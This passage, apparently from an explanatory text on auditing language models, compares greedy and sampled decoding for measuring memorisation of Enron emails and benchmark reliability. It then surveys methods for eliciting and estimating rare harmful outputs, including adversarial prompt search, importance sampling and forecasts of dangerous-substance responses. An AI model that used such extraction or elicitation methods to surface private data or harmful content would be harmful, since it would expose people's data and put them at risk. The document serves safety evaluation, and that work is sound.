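Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron company emails, which were in the training data. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages, while sampling could reproduce 9.04% with enough attempts. For a model with 12 billion, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The researchers sampled from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which gives many passages a probability of exactly zero. Sampling from all tokens would eventually reproduce every passage.

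Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but random sampling reproduces it only about once in 194 attempts. For the smaller model, it took more than 17 samples per passage for the share of passages with an even chance of appearing to match the greedy rate. The two measures can also rank models differently. Greedy decoding reproduced more passages from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling reproduced more from GPT-Neo for any number of attempts and required probability.

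With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. After 500,000 samples, 0.3% of the unseen passages had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Spam may be harder or easier to predict than office email, so the control is imperfect, but the difference is large, and exact matches of 50 tokens are evidently hard to produce by guessing.

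### Greedy and sampled scores on capability tests

A greedy audit can also misrepresent what a model can do. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy scores with the average over 16 to 128 plain samples per question. The table shows three of the models tested, all now old, with the greedy score first in each cell.

| Model | Programming (HumanEval) | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
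|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5, 31.8 | 67.6, 64.4 | 26.8, 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7, 48.2 | 83.5, 72.0 | 18.2, 19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6, 84.1 | 84.5, 83.8 | 49.6, 50.1 |

Greedy decoding was usually better when a problem had a definite answer, especially in programming, where one wrong token can break the code. On general requests, the differences were small and mostly favored sampling. On difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 when both used greedy decoding, but lost 16.1 to 18.4 when both used sampling.

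Song and colleagues describe a math problem that greedy decoding got right and 89% of 128 samples got wrong. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if that comes to more than $10 per class attended. He must attend at least six, so he can miss four. The greedy answer was four, but the model reached it by subtracting the $6 price of a class from the $10 limit. Grading only the final answer would count this as a success, but the samples better indicate how well the model understood the problem.

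Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, make a broader case against deterministic inference, in which the same prompt always produces the same output. According to them, it hides failures when someone rewords an instruction, makes abilities that emerge in larger models harder to see, removes the alternative lines of reasoning that voting methods need, and underestimates rare unsafe outputs. They distinguish three kinds of stability:

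- Bitwise determinism means identical outputs on every run.
- Distributional reproducibility means that each kind of output keeps the same frequency.
- Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning or result does not.

They want developers to aim for distributional reproducibility and semantic stability. But their objections mostly apply to greedy decoding, which is not the same as deterministic computation. A developer who records the random numbers used for sampling and reruns the same calculations can reproduce sampled outputs exactly, and those outputs still follow the model's distribution. An auditor can also find failures that appear when a prompt is reworded by generating one greedy answer for each version.

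In practice, greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order can depend on which other requests a server is processing. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.0% and 49.9%, these small differences can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy on the same test varied by ten points or more between runs at a temperature of zero.

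### Success on one try and success every time

Current models do much better than those of 2024, but a model that scores high on one try can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar ones. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

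Scattered errors should produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. If all the errors came from a few families that the model always failed, the share of families it passed would stay at 97%. The best models also succeeded at least once in every family, so no family was beyond their ability.

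For the best five models, then, the stricter score mostly reflects the same small error rate adding up over several attempts. This still matters to users, because a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without an error only 54% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, so models that look similar when a single success is enough can differ greatly in reliability.

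### When one output is enough

The main advantage of auditing a single output per prompt is that it takes less compute. An auditor with 10,000 prompts may be able to generate 10,000 answers but not 3 million. This is not a reason to choose the greedy answer, though, because one plain sample per prompt takes the same compute and gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate under plain sampling.

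Repeatability is a better reason for greedy decoding. If a developer changes a model and its greedy answer changes, random sampling isn't the cause. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some scientific audits. Sampling makes small changes harder to detect. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the programming test varied by 18 points between the best and worst of 128 sampled runs, so a developer can't tell from a single sampled run whether an update improved the score by five points.

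A greedy audit is also appropriate if the deployed system uses greedy decoding. Each prompt then has only one possible output, apart from rounding effects, and the auditor can read it directly. Users still send different prompts, so the audit has to cover enough of them. If one prompt in a million makes the greedy answer harmful, an auditor needs about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of finding one, the same number of samples needed to find a one-in-a-million harmful output under random sampling.

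A greedy answer can show what a model favors when most of the probability is on one answer. Post-trained models with a low branching factor often come close to this on short questions. Taking a few samples is an easy way to check. If 20 samples all agree in substance with the greedy answer, the model probably gives other answers no more than about 15% of the time.

### Searching for the worst output

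Auditors can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to appear in random samples. They can optimize prompts, ask another model to write difficult ones, or train the model to bring out the behavior. A single success proves that the behavior is possible but, as with the inputs that most activate a neuron, doesn't show how common it is.

Jones and colleagues describe how such a search can mislead by finding cases too rare ever to come up in practice, or by missing common ones because it looks in the wrong place or stops too early. If a search finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the search didn't test a random sample of the prompts people use.

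Importance sampling can turn a search for failures into an estimate of the failure rate. The auditor draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common, then weights each input x that causes the failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the real distribution. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of inputs drawn.

For example, a fair coin gives at least 90 heads in 100 flips with a probability of 1.5 × 10^−17, so an auditor would almost never see this happen by flipping one. The auditor can instead flip a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, which reaches 90 heads in 58% of runs. A sequence with exactly 90 heads is about 10^16 times less likely under the fair coin, so it gets a weight of about 10^−16, while runs with fewer than 90 heads get a weight of zero. After 1,000 runs, the average weight would typically be within about 7% of the true probability.

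In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied this to small language models with one to four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's most probable next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Their search distribution has the same form as the ideal KL-penalized model, with the target token's score in place of the reward.

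To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times, so the measured values for the smallest probabilities are also rough.

Another method doesn't have to find a single failure. It splits the model's internal activations into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, and treats the two as independent. Pairing every one of 65,536 examples of the first part with every one of 65,536 remainders gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

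Importance sampling was more accurate, although both methods were better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are nearly impossible to find but have probabilities that are easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fixed-length code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit code, but the probability of getting that code is clearly about 2^−256.

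It is unclear whether this will work for realistic audits. The experiments cover single tokens and random strings, while harmful behavior may involve a long plan and depend on a conversation. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also point out that the search methods often find no example of the rarest outputs and so estimate their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring method gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, which they avoided by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor of a real system wouldn't know those probabilities.

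Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimated risk is zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. They also propose reaching a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal activations closest to producing the target, copies them and varies the copies. This avoids a search through text but relies on an approximate model of which activations are normal.

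The best method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method was better in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines activations could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor screening for a catastrophe might prefer overestimates, but someone deciding which of many alarms to investigate might not.

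### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues start from ordinary queries instead of a search. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behavior. Even if 100 queries produce no failures, some will have been more likely to fail than others, and those differences help estimate what would happen with 100,000 queries.

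They distinguish the highest elicitation probability among all the queries from the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one sampled answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although greedy decoding might not show a failure on any of them.

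To forecast the highest probability, they use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line to these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each one.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one in 100,000.

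On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−3.4, or about 1 in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

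Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

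Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were more accurate there, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the researchers excluded cases where the test had already found a query with a probability of 50% or more.

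The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. People trying to misuse a model change their queries when an attempt fails, so the deployment distribution can shift toward whatever works. Importance sampling has the same limitation because its correction depends on p(x), the probability that someone will send a particular input x. The auditor can calculate p(x) for random strings but usually doesn't know it for real users.
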